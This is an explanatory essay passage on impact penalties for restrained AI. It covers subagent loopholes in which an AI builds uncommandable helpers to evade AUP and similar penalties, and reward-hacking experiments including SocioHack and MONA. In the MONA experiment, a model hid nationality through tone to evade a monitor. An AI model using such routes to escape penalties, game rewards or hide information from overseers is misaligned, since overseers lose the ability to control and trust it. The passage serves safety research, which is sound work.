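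Armstrong adds that the escape works only if the AI can create the helper within its own limit, so a penalty still protects people where helpers are hard to make. But a length penalty covers only the text of the plan, and a KL budget covers only the AI's own actions, not what the helper does. A quantiliser does somewhat better, because it rarely starts an unrestrained helper if trusted people hardly ever do. But once the helper exists, nothing keeps its choices close to what people would do.

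### Houshalter's four replies

Houshalter thought that in many cases the AI couldn't submit a copy of itself, because a penalty on plan length would require its code to be very short. This works well against a literal copy, since a neural network with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, far too much for any plan under a serious length penalty. But a plan can refer to a program without containing it, as in the 13-word instruction "Run the file this plan came from, with the penalty set to zero."

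Houshalter also suggested preventing the AI from reading its own code, just as people can't read theirs. To build a helper, it would then have to reinvent AI, and the penalty on computation would discourage that. When a reader suggested something similar in response to Armstrong's post, Armstrong called it "another failure point". The AI might learn how it works by watching itself run, and a world where one AI has been built will have plenty of tools for building others.

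The barrier is still worth having because it works whatever the AI's objective is. How much it adds depends on where the restraint is. If training has built the restraint into the network's parameters, a plain copy keeps it, and removing it without damaging the network's abilities would probably take more training. If the restraint is a separate program that scores the network's proposals, the AI only has to get the network running without that program.

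A copy also needs a computer to run on, so the plan has to include getting one. This is an obstacle if a person carries out the plan by hand, because they would have to install an unexplained program. Software carrying out the plan would already have a computer, so this requirement would be little obstacle.

Finally, the AI has to make the copy care about paperclips. Houshalter compares this to the value loading problem, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend. This argument is weak for a modified copy, which already has the goal and only needs the penalty removed, but stronger for a helper designed from scratch. A reader of Armstrong's post pointed out that people are powerful minds and still find it very hard to make agents that share their aims. Someone answered in another comment that people would be much better at it if they could copy and modify their brains.

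The AI also has an easier problem than its builders. The builders want an AI whose goals are good for people, while the AI needs only a 90% chance that the paperclips arrive, so a helper that gets the paperclips by harmful means would be good enough.

### When a helper is one instruction away

All four replies assume that capable agents are hard to make or run. An AI that can call an existing model, as in plan D, avoids nearly all of that difficulty. It can make the call in one line, state the goal in ordinary language, and use someone else's code and computers.

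Recent systems already give an agent access to other models or make those models part of its decisions. Examples include Overman and Bayati's overseers and the cooperating agents in METR's account of the Hugging Face attack. In neither case did a restrained agent create an unrestrained one to escape a penalty, but an agent in such a setting wouldn't need to reinvent AI to get help.

Where agents routinely start other agents, a trusted distribution based on their behaviour offers little protection, and a complete ban on helpers would rule out a lot of useful work. But the calls that start helpers may pass through software that the builder controls. That software could refuse calls to unapproved models, apply the same restraint to every new agent and add each one's computation to the first agent's total. This is much easier than finding a copy on an unknown machine, though it covers only helpers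 started through that software.

### What counts as a helper

A general rule against helpers needs a definition of "helper", and Armstrong thinks it is almost impossible to write one. He asks whether the term covers a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be art or a slow computer. Naiff and Goel add that, without building anything, an AI could persuade a person to do its bidding.

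Armstrong's best attempt defines helpers as intelligences that plan and react to events. A meteor heading for Earth would normally have a large influence on the future. A planning agent would divert it, and the absence of that influence would reveal the agent. The AI could evade this definition by programming its helpers not to react in the way it describes.

He tried again in January 2016, in *Tackling the subagent problem*. One rule he considers is that the AI's influence must end if the AI stops. The AI could satisfy this rule by creating powerful helpers that would carefully reverse their work if anyone destroyed the AI. He then tries to identify helpers by how much information they process. In his example, an AI called Clippy wants a paperclip that lies behind one of 100 doors, and opening any door seals the others for ever. Clippy is about to go to sleep, shortly before an announcement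 reveals the right door, but can program a robot to go instead. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, while one that listens to the announcement succeeds every time. The difference shows how much the robot decides for itself.

Adding a guard makes the example harder. A robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, one with a cannon has to see where he is standing, and an unarmed one has to bargain with him or trick him. The robot with the bomb processes the least information, so it would seem the least like an agent on this scale, even though it is more dangerous than the robot that negotiates. Armstrong expected the approach to fail "without something more".

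### A helper that leaves the AI's abilities unchanged

AUP doesn't avoid the need for a definition, because a powerful helper doesn't always increase the AI's ability to pursue the extra goals. *Appendix*, a post from Armstrong's 2020 series on helpers, describes an example in a gridworld.

A robot has to get a blue button pressed at the far end of a very long corridor. Alcoves along the way contain teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which stands for becoming very powerful. To discourage the robot from gaining this power, the penalty tracks its ability to reach a red button that is accessible only by teleporting.

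Suppose that reaching the red button is worth 1, less 10% for every turn it takes. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter and needs a third turn to teleport, so its ability is 0.9³, or 0.729. The penalty compares each action with waiting for one turn:

| What the robot does | Ability after acting | Ability after waiting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps towards a teleporter | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
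| Builds a helper beside itself | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Switches the helper on | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Waits while the helper works | same as waiting | same as waiting | 0 |

If the penalty has enough weight, a robot without a helper zigzags down the corridor and stays at least two moves from any teleporter. The robot can instead stay where it is and build a helper that is programmed not to carry it to the red button. The robot's own quickest route there then doesn't change, so the penalty is zero. The helper walks to a teleporter, teleports to the blue button and presses it, which earns the robot its reward. This plan is better whenever walking to the button would take the robot at least three turns longer than building the helper.

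In the comments, Armstrong explains that the helper can have the same objective as the first robot, including the penalty. The penalty still refers to the first robot's abilities, so it doesn't limit the helper's power as long as the helper strengthens or weakens the first robot enough to keep those abilities steady.

### Looking further ahead

A builder can extend the comparison over several turns of waiting after each action, so that it includes what the helper does in that time. Once the helper exists, this amounts to comparing the world with one in which the robot never acted. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, which summarises Armstrong's series, shows that a helper can still get round a penalty on gains in ability.

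In its main example, the robot starts eight moves from the red button and incurs a penalty for getting any closer. It has to take a 28-turn detour to the blue button, but a helper can go straight there in nine turns. Building a helper therefore saves time if the construction takes fewer than 19 turns. The helper passes right beside the red button, but the robot stays eight moves away, so it incurs no penalty.

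This works only if the robot gives up control of the helper. If the helper would obey a shout of "go south", the robot could have the red button pressed in one turn, so the robot's measured ability would jump. The penalty therefore gives an AI a reason to create helpers that it can't command. It still limits these helpers somewhat, because a helper that was about to press the red button would also raise the robot's measured ability. In effect, the penalty becomes a weaker rule against doing something, rather than a rule against gaining the ability to do it.

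Keeping 30 extra goals steady is harder than keeping one steady. Armstrong replies that an intelligent helper could manage many constraints, and that the penalty doesn't have to be zero, only lower than if the AI did the work itself. That is plausible for a very capable AI, but his toy examples and general mathematics don't show how often an AI in a complicated world could build such a helper.

### Which impact penalties hold

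The baseline matters as much as the measure. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, from the same series, argues that a helper defeats every impact measure if the penalty compares each action only with waiting at that step. Once the helper exists, the AI waits for ever and incurs no penalty. A comparison with never having acted gives different results:

| What the penalty measures | Baseline: waiting at each step | Baseline: never having acted |
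|---|---|---|
| Changes in features of the world | helper defeats it | holds |
| The AI's losses of ability | helper defeats it | holds |
| The AI's gains in ability | helper defeats it | helper mostly defeats it |

A penalty based on the features of the world that Armstrong and Levinstein proposed counts changes to them whether the AI or its helper makes them. Penalties on losses of ability also work when there is a helper, but for a different reason. Suppose the robot is 15 moves from the red button and has to give its only legs to the helper. Its ability to reach the button drops from 0.9¹⁵, about 0.21, to zero, so it incurs a penalty. It can avoid this by building a helper that obeys it, but then the two together can still reach the button, which is the ability the penalty was meant to preserve.

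Armstrong concludes that helpers undermine AUP, which is meant to limit an AI's power, much more than they undermine relative reachability, which is meant to keep options open. Naiff and Goel are less reassured about relative reachability, because a helper lets the AI gain power, and a sufficiently powerful AI can do great harm while keeping all its options.

The never-acted baseline also brings back the AI's incentive to undo its own good work, so a builder who switches to it to deal with helpers needs another way to prevent that.

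### Charging for everything downstream

The most direct repair is to penalise the AI for everything its plan causes. If the penalty is for computation, the builder could count all the computing in the world after the AI submits its plan. The AI could then reduce its penalty by stopping people from using their computers. The builder can remove that incentive by counting only computing above the level in a world without the plan, but this also penalises the AI for harmless consequences. If the AI cures a programmer and she goes back to work, every program she runs adds to the penalty.

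The builder therefore has to decide which later events are the AI's responsibility. A reader of Armstrong's summary gave the example of Alice and Bob, whose son Carl breaks a vase. People decide who is responsible using a complex web of rules that take into account Carl's age and much else. The reader thought robust impact measures would need some of this detail about their surroundings. Another commenter called responsibility "a red herring" and expected a simple measure to be enough. The gridworld results support the first reader's view, at least for AUP, because the loophole there comes from ignoring what the helper does.

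### Measuring what the whole system can do

The builder could add the helper's abilities to the AI's instead of tracing consequences. Armstrong would like to do this but notes that somebody has to identify the helper in advance and say what it could have done. The helper might be a boulder that the robot sets rolling towards the blue button. It makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to go south, yet a helper with fixed programming can't change course either.

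The builder could avoid having to identify helpers by penalising high ability on the extra goals, no matter who has it. But the AI would then have an incentive to stop people from becoming too good at those goals, as the reader with the vase example noted about a similar change to AUP. The reply was that this is a problem only if the AI can observe the complete state of the world, and that otherwise the idea seems decent.

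The penalty could instead measure the AI's ability at its actual task, which a useful helper should increase. The AI can escape this penalty by programming the helper to waste a day if it is ready on Monday, but to start at once if it is ready on Tuesday. The job ends on the same day either way, so finishing the helper on Monday gives the AI no measured advantage over pausing. After that, the AI can wait without incurring a penalty.

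Even a perfect ban on helpers would leave a gap in penalties based on ability. Armstrong's robot could disable its ability to turn while walking. It could then walk straight past the red button to the blue one without penalty, because it could no longer turn towards the red one. The AI can lower its measured ability by restricting what it could do later, without changing what it plans to do.

*The subagent problem is really hard* suggests limiting helpers' influence rather than forbidding them. Armstrong thinks the most promising approach is to penalise the AI for leaving detectable traces, because helpers are traces and the AI would have a reason to remove them. But the same penalty encourages the AI to hide its other effects, and any surviving helpers could exploit a gap in the definition of influence. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) says the mathematics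 of proving safety when agents create other agents is "still largely open", partly because a model has to include many agents acting in the same world.

Armstrong's 2016 post also mentions restricting the AI's outputs to a specific set, so that it can't create a helper. A builder can check this restriction more easily than any measure of influence, as long as the set is small and none of its outputs can start a program or persuade a person. An AI that writes free text to people doesn't meet that condition.

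## Testing whether penalties hold while a model is being trained

The AI in Houshalter's proposal takes its penalty into account before submitting a plan. Language models learn many of their habits through reinforcement learning, in which each attempt receives a score, called a reward, and a training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many rounds, the model can learn strategies that nobody showed it, including ways to exploit loopholes.

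A penalty here is a deduction from the reward. It can only discourage behaviour that the model has produced and the scoring program has detected, so a penalty that seems sound in theory may have little effect in training.

### Rediscovering loopholes in real regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested penalties of this kind with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 come from real rules that people exploited until somebody amended them, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets. The researchers gave the model the original rules and kept the amendments as an answer key. A plan counted as rediscovering a loophole if it exploited a gap that an amendment later closed. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move the same loopholes to invented worlds, such as a magical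 academy, so that the model can't rely on what it remembers about real institutions.

The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, received the rules and the points for each outcome, and wrote plans to score as highly as possible. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, identified the actions in each plan, simulated their consequences and added up the points. After each round, the system turned any successful exploit into a new rule, so the model had to find a different one. Each run had ten rounds of six plans.

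The trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the historical loopholes, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched a real amendment. Four other models trained the same way rediscovered between 46% and 52% of the loopholes.

Reinforcement learning improved the search for real loopholes, but most of this result came from what the model could already do before training. The untrained model found 53.75% of the loopholes when the researchers took 60 plans from it in one go, and 42.81% when they showed it the growing list of new rules. In the invented worlds, the untrained model's 60 plans did better than training, with 60.60% against 52.10%.

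### Multiplying the penalties by 20

Each rule system already included penalties. On a simulated social media platform, for example, the model lost 10 points if the platform removed its content and 100 if the platform suspended its account. Liu's group multiplied the penalties by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 in all 32 historical systems and left the gains unchanged. With larger penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but the share of loopholes it found stayed largely the same. Even at 20 times the original penalties, it rediscovered most of the loopholes.

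In the airline system, the model earned a point for every dollar it saved on the fare and 50 if the traveller arrived, but lost points if the airline suspended the traveller's frequent-flyer account for breaking its terms. The model recommended hidden-city ticketing, which means buying a cheaper ticket to somewhere further on and getting off at the connection. It also told the traveller to take only carry-on luggage and not to link a frequent-flyer account to the booking. If these precautions work, the account isn't suspended, so a plan that saves the traveller $200 earns 250 points whether the penalty is 100 or 2,000.

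The reward calculation probably also weakened the effect of the larger penalties. Each valid plan's reward depended on its rank among the six plans in its group and on whether it beat the best score so far. A plan that loses 100 points may already rank last, so losing another 1,900 would not lower its reward further.

The experiment multiplied penalties for bad outcomes within the rules, such as a suspended account, so it didn't test Houshalter's proposal to penalise computation and plan length. A clever plan can avoid bad outcomes, but Houshalter's penalties would apply even if the plan succeeded. They wouldn't necessarily have prevented hidden-city ticketing, which is quick to think of and easy to describe. They might have discouraged more elaborate schemes, but nobody has run the experiment with them.

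### Restraining the training process

In three of the historical systems (insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy), Liu and colleagues also tried to restrain the training itself. They made the model's word choices less random, penalised its KL divergence from its starting point, adjusted the variety of its output, and periodically discarded what it had learned. Without these measures, the model found 70% of the loopholes on average.

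| Restraint | Average share of loopholes found |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Less random choice of words, strongest setting | 0.57 |
| KL penalty, five strengths | 0.67 to 0.73 |
| Adjusted variety of output, three strengths | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Discarding what it learned every three steps | 0.67 |

Even the best result is a small improvement. The historical systems seem to have ten amendments each, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.57 means 17 loopholes out of 30 instead of 21. The KL results don't improve steadily as the penalty gets stronger, which suggests that much of the variation is chance. Reducing randomness narrows the range of plans the model tries, so it may hinder honest solutions as well as loopholes.

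The weak effect of the KL penalty is less surprising given that the untrained model already found about half the historical loopholes. Even a penalty that kept the model exactly at that starting point would have left it able to find many of them.

Liu's group presents its results as evidence of how models find loopholes, not as a measurement of real damage. The simulations simplify how institutions work, and the answer key contains only loopholes that somebody had already noticed. Gemini 3 Flash both simulated the institutions and judged whether each strategy matched an amendment. It agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of 100 sample pairs, although the two people who first labelled them agreed with each other on only 83. The group acknowledges that the judge may give broad strategies too much credit. For example, the judge matched the airline plan to nine of the ten amendments, although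 several of them concern return tickets or visas, which do not appear in the plan.

### When more training lowers the true score

Older experiments show more clearly when a restraint helps. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a separate model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy objective, and a chatbot that optimises the score for long enough starts to give worse answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using language models from the GPT-3 series.

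The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, because asking people to judge so many answers would have been too expensive. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. The chatbot optimised a small model's score, while the researchers tracked the large model's score and treated it as the true one.

The true score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the chatbot's KL divergence from its starting point, two formulas fit the results:

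**Picking the best of n answers: true score = d(α − βd)**

**Reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)**

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the first formula, the true score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. The score returns to zero when d is 5, so that much selection gains nothing. The researchers fitted the first formula to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

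Larger reward models allowed more optimisation before the true score fell. More training data did too, but its effect was less regular, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao's group found no explicit law for it. A more capable chatbot didn't exploit the reward model more, since chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak true scores at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and true scores. This is mildly reassuring, but we can infer little from two sizes of a fairly weak model about a system that can plan an attack on its scorer.

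A KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It made the true score level off sooner, but at any given divergence, the true score was no better than without the penalty. The penalty can still be valuable, because a chatbot whose training stops near the peak of the true score is better than one trained past it. But the builder has to know where that peak is, and can't find it from the proxy score, which rises both before and after it. Gao and colleagues warn that their result on the penalty may be particularly sensitive to the settings they used.

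They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than picking the best of n answers for a similar effect. A builder therefore can't reuse one method's safe KL limit for another.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the work to methods that learn from people's preferences without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too. In these experiments, correcting for the length of answers didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This is some evidence against relying on a length penalty alone, although it concerns padding in a chatbot's answers, not an agent's plans.

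### Penalising unusual situations as well as unusual actions

A small change in how an agent acts can have a large effect on the states it reaches. Suppose an AI controls a diabetic patient's insulin and its proxy objective rewards it for saving money. It could give slightly less insulin at each dose than a normal controller would. A KL penalty on each action would be small because the AI still acts much like a normal controller, even as the patient's blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

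Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore penalise changes in occupancy, meaning how often the agent finds itself in each situation and takes each action there. They start from a looser definition of a hackable proxy than the one Skalse and colleagues use. A reasonable proxy only has to correlate with the true goal in the situations encountered by an ordinary agent, which they call the base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces a worse result on the true goal than the base policy does. In ordinary traffic, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter journey times. But a fleet of self-driving cars trained to raise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely while everyone else waited indefinitely.

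They also replace KL divergence with χ² divergence:

**χ²(P‖D) = E_P[P/D − 1]**

χ² divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when the agent does something that was very rare under the trusted distribution D. An agent with the same KL limit as a 1% quantiliser could raise the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 38%. With the same χ² limit as that quantiliser, which is 99, it could raise the chance to only about 1%.

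If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true goal under the base policy, and gains are in standard deviations, Laidlaw's group proves that:

**true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))**

Suppose an agent gains 1.8 on the proxy with a χ² divergence of 4. If r is 0.8, the true gain is at least 0.75. If r is 0.4, the lower limit is slightly below zero, so the agent may have made things worse. The proof assumes that the agent never does anything the base policy would never do.

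The researchers tested the penalties in five simulations: the traffic and insulin problems, a pandemic in which the AI sets lockdown rules, a chatbot, and a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. They trained each agent five times at each penalty strength. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength (higher is better).

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
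|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy, no optimisation | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True goal | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

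Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that came from optimising the proxy alone. But in the pandemic and insulin simulations, penalties on actions did no better than leaving the base policy unchanged. The occupancy penalty achieved about 86% of the possible improvement in the insulin simulation and 84% in traffic, but only 11% in the pandemic. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalising occupancy is the same as penalising actions. This is also true of SocioHack, where each attempt was a single plan, so an occupancy penalty would have worked no differently from an action penalty.

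These results probably overstate how well the method works, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength. A builder who could measure the true reward would have much less need for a proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) make this criticism in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, after retesting the method in the same five simulations. They also found that the agents still entered some situations the base policy never entered, where the guarantee doesn't apply. The network that estimates how unusual a situation is had been trained too little, and training it more thoroughly reduced the problem.

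Liu, Sun and Zheng's own method trains the agent against the worst true goal consistent with the assumed correlation. It did better than the earlier method in the worst case, as expected, since it optimises for that case. It also held up well when they sampled 1,000 possible true goals at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations. The builder still has to estimate the correlation, and they say there is no principled way to choose the best value.

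### Removing the reward for multi-step loopholes

To exploit some loopholes, an agent must first take a preparatory step that earns no reward by itself but increases the reward from a later step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) developed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), which removes the incentive for that preparation instead of penalising the loophole.

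Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow from it:

**reward now + expected later rewards**

MONA replaces the second term with an overseer's opinion:

**reward now + the overseer's approval**

The overseer, which may be a person or another model, judges whether the action looks useful for the rest of the task, without seeing how it turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

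One experiment used a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. A robot earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. A camera ends the task after the first box, but if the robot blocks the camera's view, it can push in a second. Suppose the honest route, pushing in one box, takes 10 moves, and the dishonest route, blocking the camera and pushing in two, takes 30. The honest route earns 0.9 and the dishonest route earns 1.7, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera gets no credit for the second box.

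*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast using the original researchers' published data, without repeating the full training. A neural network trained normally used the loophole in 91.5% of cases and did the job as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and a perfect overseer, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

The other two experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, even if they were too simple. After ordinary training, it wrote trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of good tests. The result held across ten runs of each method.

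The second concerned loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way almost never triggered this penalty, but it still conveyed nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

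In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. It still avoided the word and hid the information in its tone. The penalty therefore didn't teach the model to hide nationality, but it didn't stop the model from using it either.

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve, because an overseer that judges actions by their results brings back the incentive that MONA removes. In another loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model would reach from the rewritten application. The hidden signals returned because the copy responded to them.

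MONA also doesn't help with loopholes that take a single step. The programming model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. In the paperclip example, charging the boxes to a stranger's account might be a single step, in which case MONA would prevent it only if the overseer noticed and disapproved. Farquhar's group says the builder should divide the task into steps small enough to evaluate accurately. MONA may also make an agent less capable, since the agent can't learn excellent strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm.

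### Four things to measure

To find out whether a restraint works, a builder should record how long the model takes to find its first loophole, what share of the loopholes it finds, how severe they are, and how much useful work the restraint costs. Here are some invented results for three versions of the same model:

| | No restraint | Larger penalties for bad outcomes | Computation charge |
|---|---|---|---|
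| First loophole | attempt 5 | attempt 25 | attempt 6 |
| Share of known loopholes found | 60% | 58% | 55% |
| Average severity, from 1 to 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Useful tasks completed | 90% | 85% | 80% |

The computation charge looks almost useless on the first two measures, but Houshalter promised only that attempts at loopholes would be less powerful, which should show up in their severity. When Liu's group multiplied the penalties, they reported the time to the first loophole and the share of loopholes found, but not whether the remaining loopholes were milder. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether larger penalties reduced the harm.

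Delaying the first loophole helps only if training stops before the model finds it. The builder should count attempts instead of hours, since faster hardware reduces the hours needed, and should run the test for more attempts than the planned training will use. SocioHack extended five of its runs from 10 rounds to 100. The model's best scores mostly came early, but it kept finding new loopholes to the end, between 12 and 65 in each system. Some later plans repeated earlier tricks, reworded to fit the new rules.

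Measuring the share of loopholes requires an answer key, which the builder can get by planting loopholes or by removing known repairs. The key will be incomplete. In SocioHack's historical systems, 12.8% of the trained model's distinct strategies matched no amendment, and somebody has to check whether these are new loopholes or mistakes. A detector such as TRACE may help find loopholes nobody planted. How often the model uses a loophole once it has found one also matters. The robot in Camera Dropbox had only one loophole to find, and used it more than nine times out of ten.

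Severity scores can mislead unless the builder also checks whether the plan would work. Liu's group had Gemini 3 Flash rate strategies from 1 to 4 for severity and feasibility. In the historical systems, a method that repeatedly combined and altered the untrained model's plans scored 2.95 for severity but only 1.91 for feasibility, because it tended to invent details about the institutions. The trained model's strategies scored 1.93 for severity and 2.80 for feasibility. A restraint that led a model to propose workable frauds instead of implausible catastrophes would lower the average severity but make the system more dangerous to use.

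To measure the useful work lost, the builder needs a test of the real goal that isn't used in training, like the separate programming tests in the MONA experiments. The builder should run it throughout training, since the true score may rise and then fall, and compare the results with both the untrained model and an unrestrained one. Otherwise, a restraint that stops the model from learning can look like a complete success. When Heath replaced MONA's perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples, the robot never used the loophole in the best run, but it did the job as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. A fairer test would train the restrained model until it did as much useful work as the unrestrained one, if it ever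 could, and then compare how much each exploits loopholes.

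## Choosing tasks for a restrained AI, and what restraint does not supply

How much a restraint limits an AI's usefulness depends on the task. An AI that has to keep its thinking and its effects on the world to a minimum can still plan next month's shifts at a clinic, but it would struggle to cure a disease.

### Which tasks suit a restrained AI

A suitable task has an end point, so the AI has a reason to stop. People can check the result without trusting the AI. The task also needs only a modest search, because any penalty on computation has to be weak enough to allow the search the task needs.

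| Task | Has an end point | Easy to check | Needs only a modest search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a clinic's shifts for next month | yes | yes | yes |
| Factorise a 1,000-digit number | yes | yes | often no |
| Find a cure for a disease | yes | only through long trials | no |
| Raise a company's profits | no | partly | no |
| Design a friendly AI | yes | no | no |

Factorising can be a risky task for a restrained AI, although it looks like the safest because anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors together. Finding the factors can take more computation than the whole world has available, so an AI that must succeed with little computation might steal them from whoever chose the number.

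A finite task can also leave an AI a lot of freedom. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* describes a magic broomstick that has to carry out some policy with at least a 95% chance of filling a cauldron at least 90% full. The broomstick can do this with limited time and effort, but it can also do it by flooding the workshop, and the rule doesn't stop it from destroying the world afterwards.

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* makes the same point with an order to paint every car on Earth pink. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. The AI must not paint the cars white and light them with pink lamps, paint everything in case some of it is a car, or choose a poisonous paint because it is cheaper. It also needs an abort button that stops any machines it has built. One suggestion is to allow only plans that the AI could, at any point,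 quickly convert into low-impact ones.

A builder might try to give the AI only the abilities its task needs. One reader of *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* wanted AIs that are better than people at one specific thing and know nothing of the psychology they would need to persuade people to release them from confinement. Arbital's *Limited AGI* warns that this is harder than it looks. A general AI doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so nobody can set the two at different strengths.

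### Getting a large benefit from low-impact AIs

An impact penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. Armstrong and Levinstein look for ways to exempt the intended benefit from the penalty. They point out that people can't list every harm in advance but can often describe the benefit they want.

The simplest approach is to exempt a message from the impact penalty. If the AI fails to switch on, another device sends a random message in its place. The penalty then compares only futures that contain the same message, so it excludes what the message says but covers everything else the AI does. This blocks other routes to power, but the message itself may still be dangerous.

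Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest exempting a chosen result from the impact penalty. Suppose the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and its owners announce a year later whether that stock did best. If the AI were off, a random choice would lead to the same announcement once in 1,000 times. The penalty compares the world where the AI's choice won with the world where a lucky guess won, and the two should look much alike. They call the AI a "probability pump" because it raises the probability of a good result that could have happened anyway. The choice of stock also carries only about 10 bits of information, which leaves little room for anything harmful.

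Their most ambitious example concerns an asteroid heading for Earth. A laser can deflect it, but a single low-impact AI won't aim the laser because saving the Earth would be an enormous change. They therefore use two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate, and each has a small chance of failing to switch on. Each AI's objective counts only futures in which the other is off.

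Alice's best choice follows in three steps:

1. If Bob is off, nobody supplies the right y-coordinate.
2. The laser then misses, whatever x-coordinate Alice gives.
3. Giving the correct x-coordinate therefore earns Alice its full score and changes almost nothing.

The same steps lead Bob to give the correct y-coordinate. Suppose each AI fails to switch on once in 1,000 times. Alice can be 99.9% sure that Bob is on, but its objective ignores the futures in which he is. Both coordinates arrive 99.8% of the time, and when they do, the laser hits the asteroid. The penalty still discourages Alice from escaping or hiding something dangerous in its coordinate, since either would change the world even with Bob off.

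Most tasks are harder to split between two AIs than a pair of coordinates. One reader found a way to split a yes-or-no question, such as whether a new drug is safe. People choose a second, unimportant question that AIs can answer and people can't, where yes and no are equally likely. One AI answers the unimportant question. The other says yes if the two questions have the same answer and no if they don't. Each answer alone looks like a coin toss, but anyone with both can work out whether the drug is safe.

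### Why the asteroid scheme may fail

The scheme works only if Alice and Bob can't observe each other. If they were mobile robots, each would see the other working, even though its own objective counted only futures in which the other was off. They would need complicated explanations for what they saw, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined.

A more serious problem is that Alice's restraint applies only when Bob is off, and Bob is nearly always on. Alice would incur no penalty for building a robot that does nothing if Bob is off and starts a nuclear war if Bob is on. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could instead learn a general idea of low impact, such as "don't take over the world", and apply it whether or not the other AI is on. But the robot's rule counts as low impact in every case the AI would learn from. The rule looks contrived, but they know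 of no easy way to exclude contrived rules while keeping natural ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed a similar puzzle with the word "grue", which can mean green until a certain date and blue afterwards, so that every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue.

Vanessa Kosoy raised another objection in a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). If people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they could build a safe AI that only solves mathematical problems and ask it for both coordinates. If the AI has to work out the physics itself, the "correct" x-coordinate might have an unintended effect on the world. The penalty should discourage that effect if it would also happen with Bob off, but not if it needs both coordinates. The scheme is therefore useful mainly for problems that people can't express mathematically, which are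 also the problems where it is hardest to trust.

### Restraint for one important job

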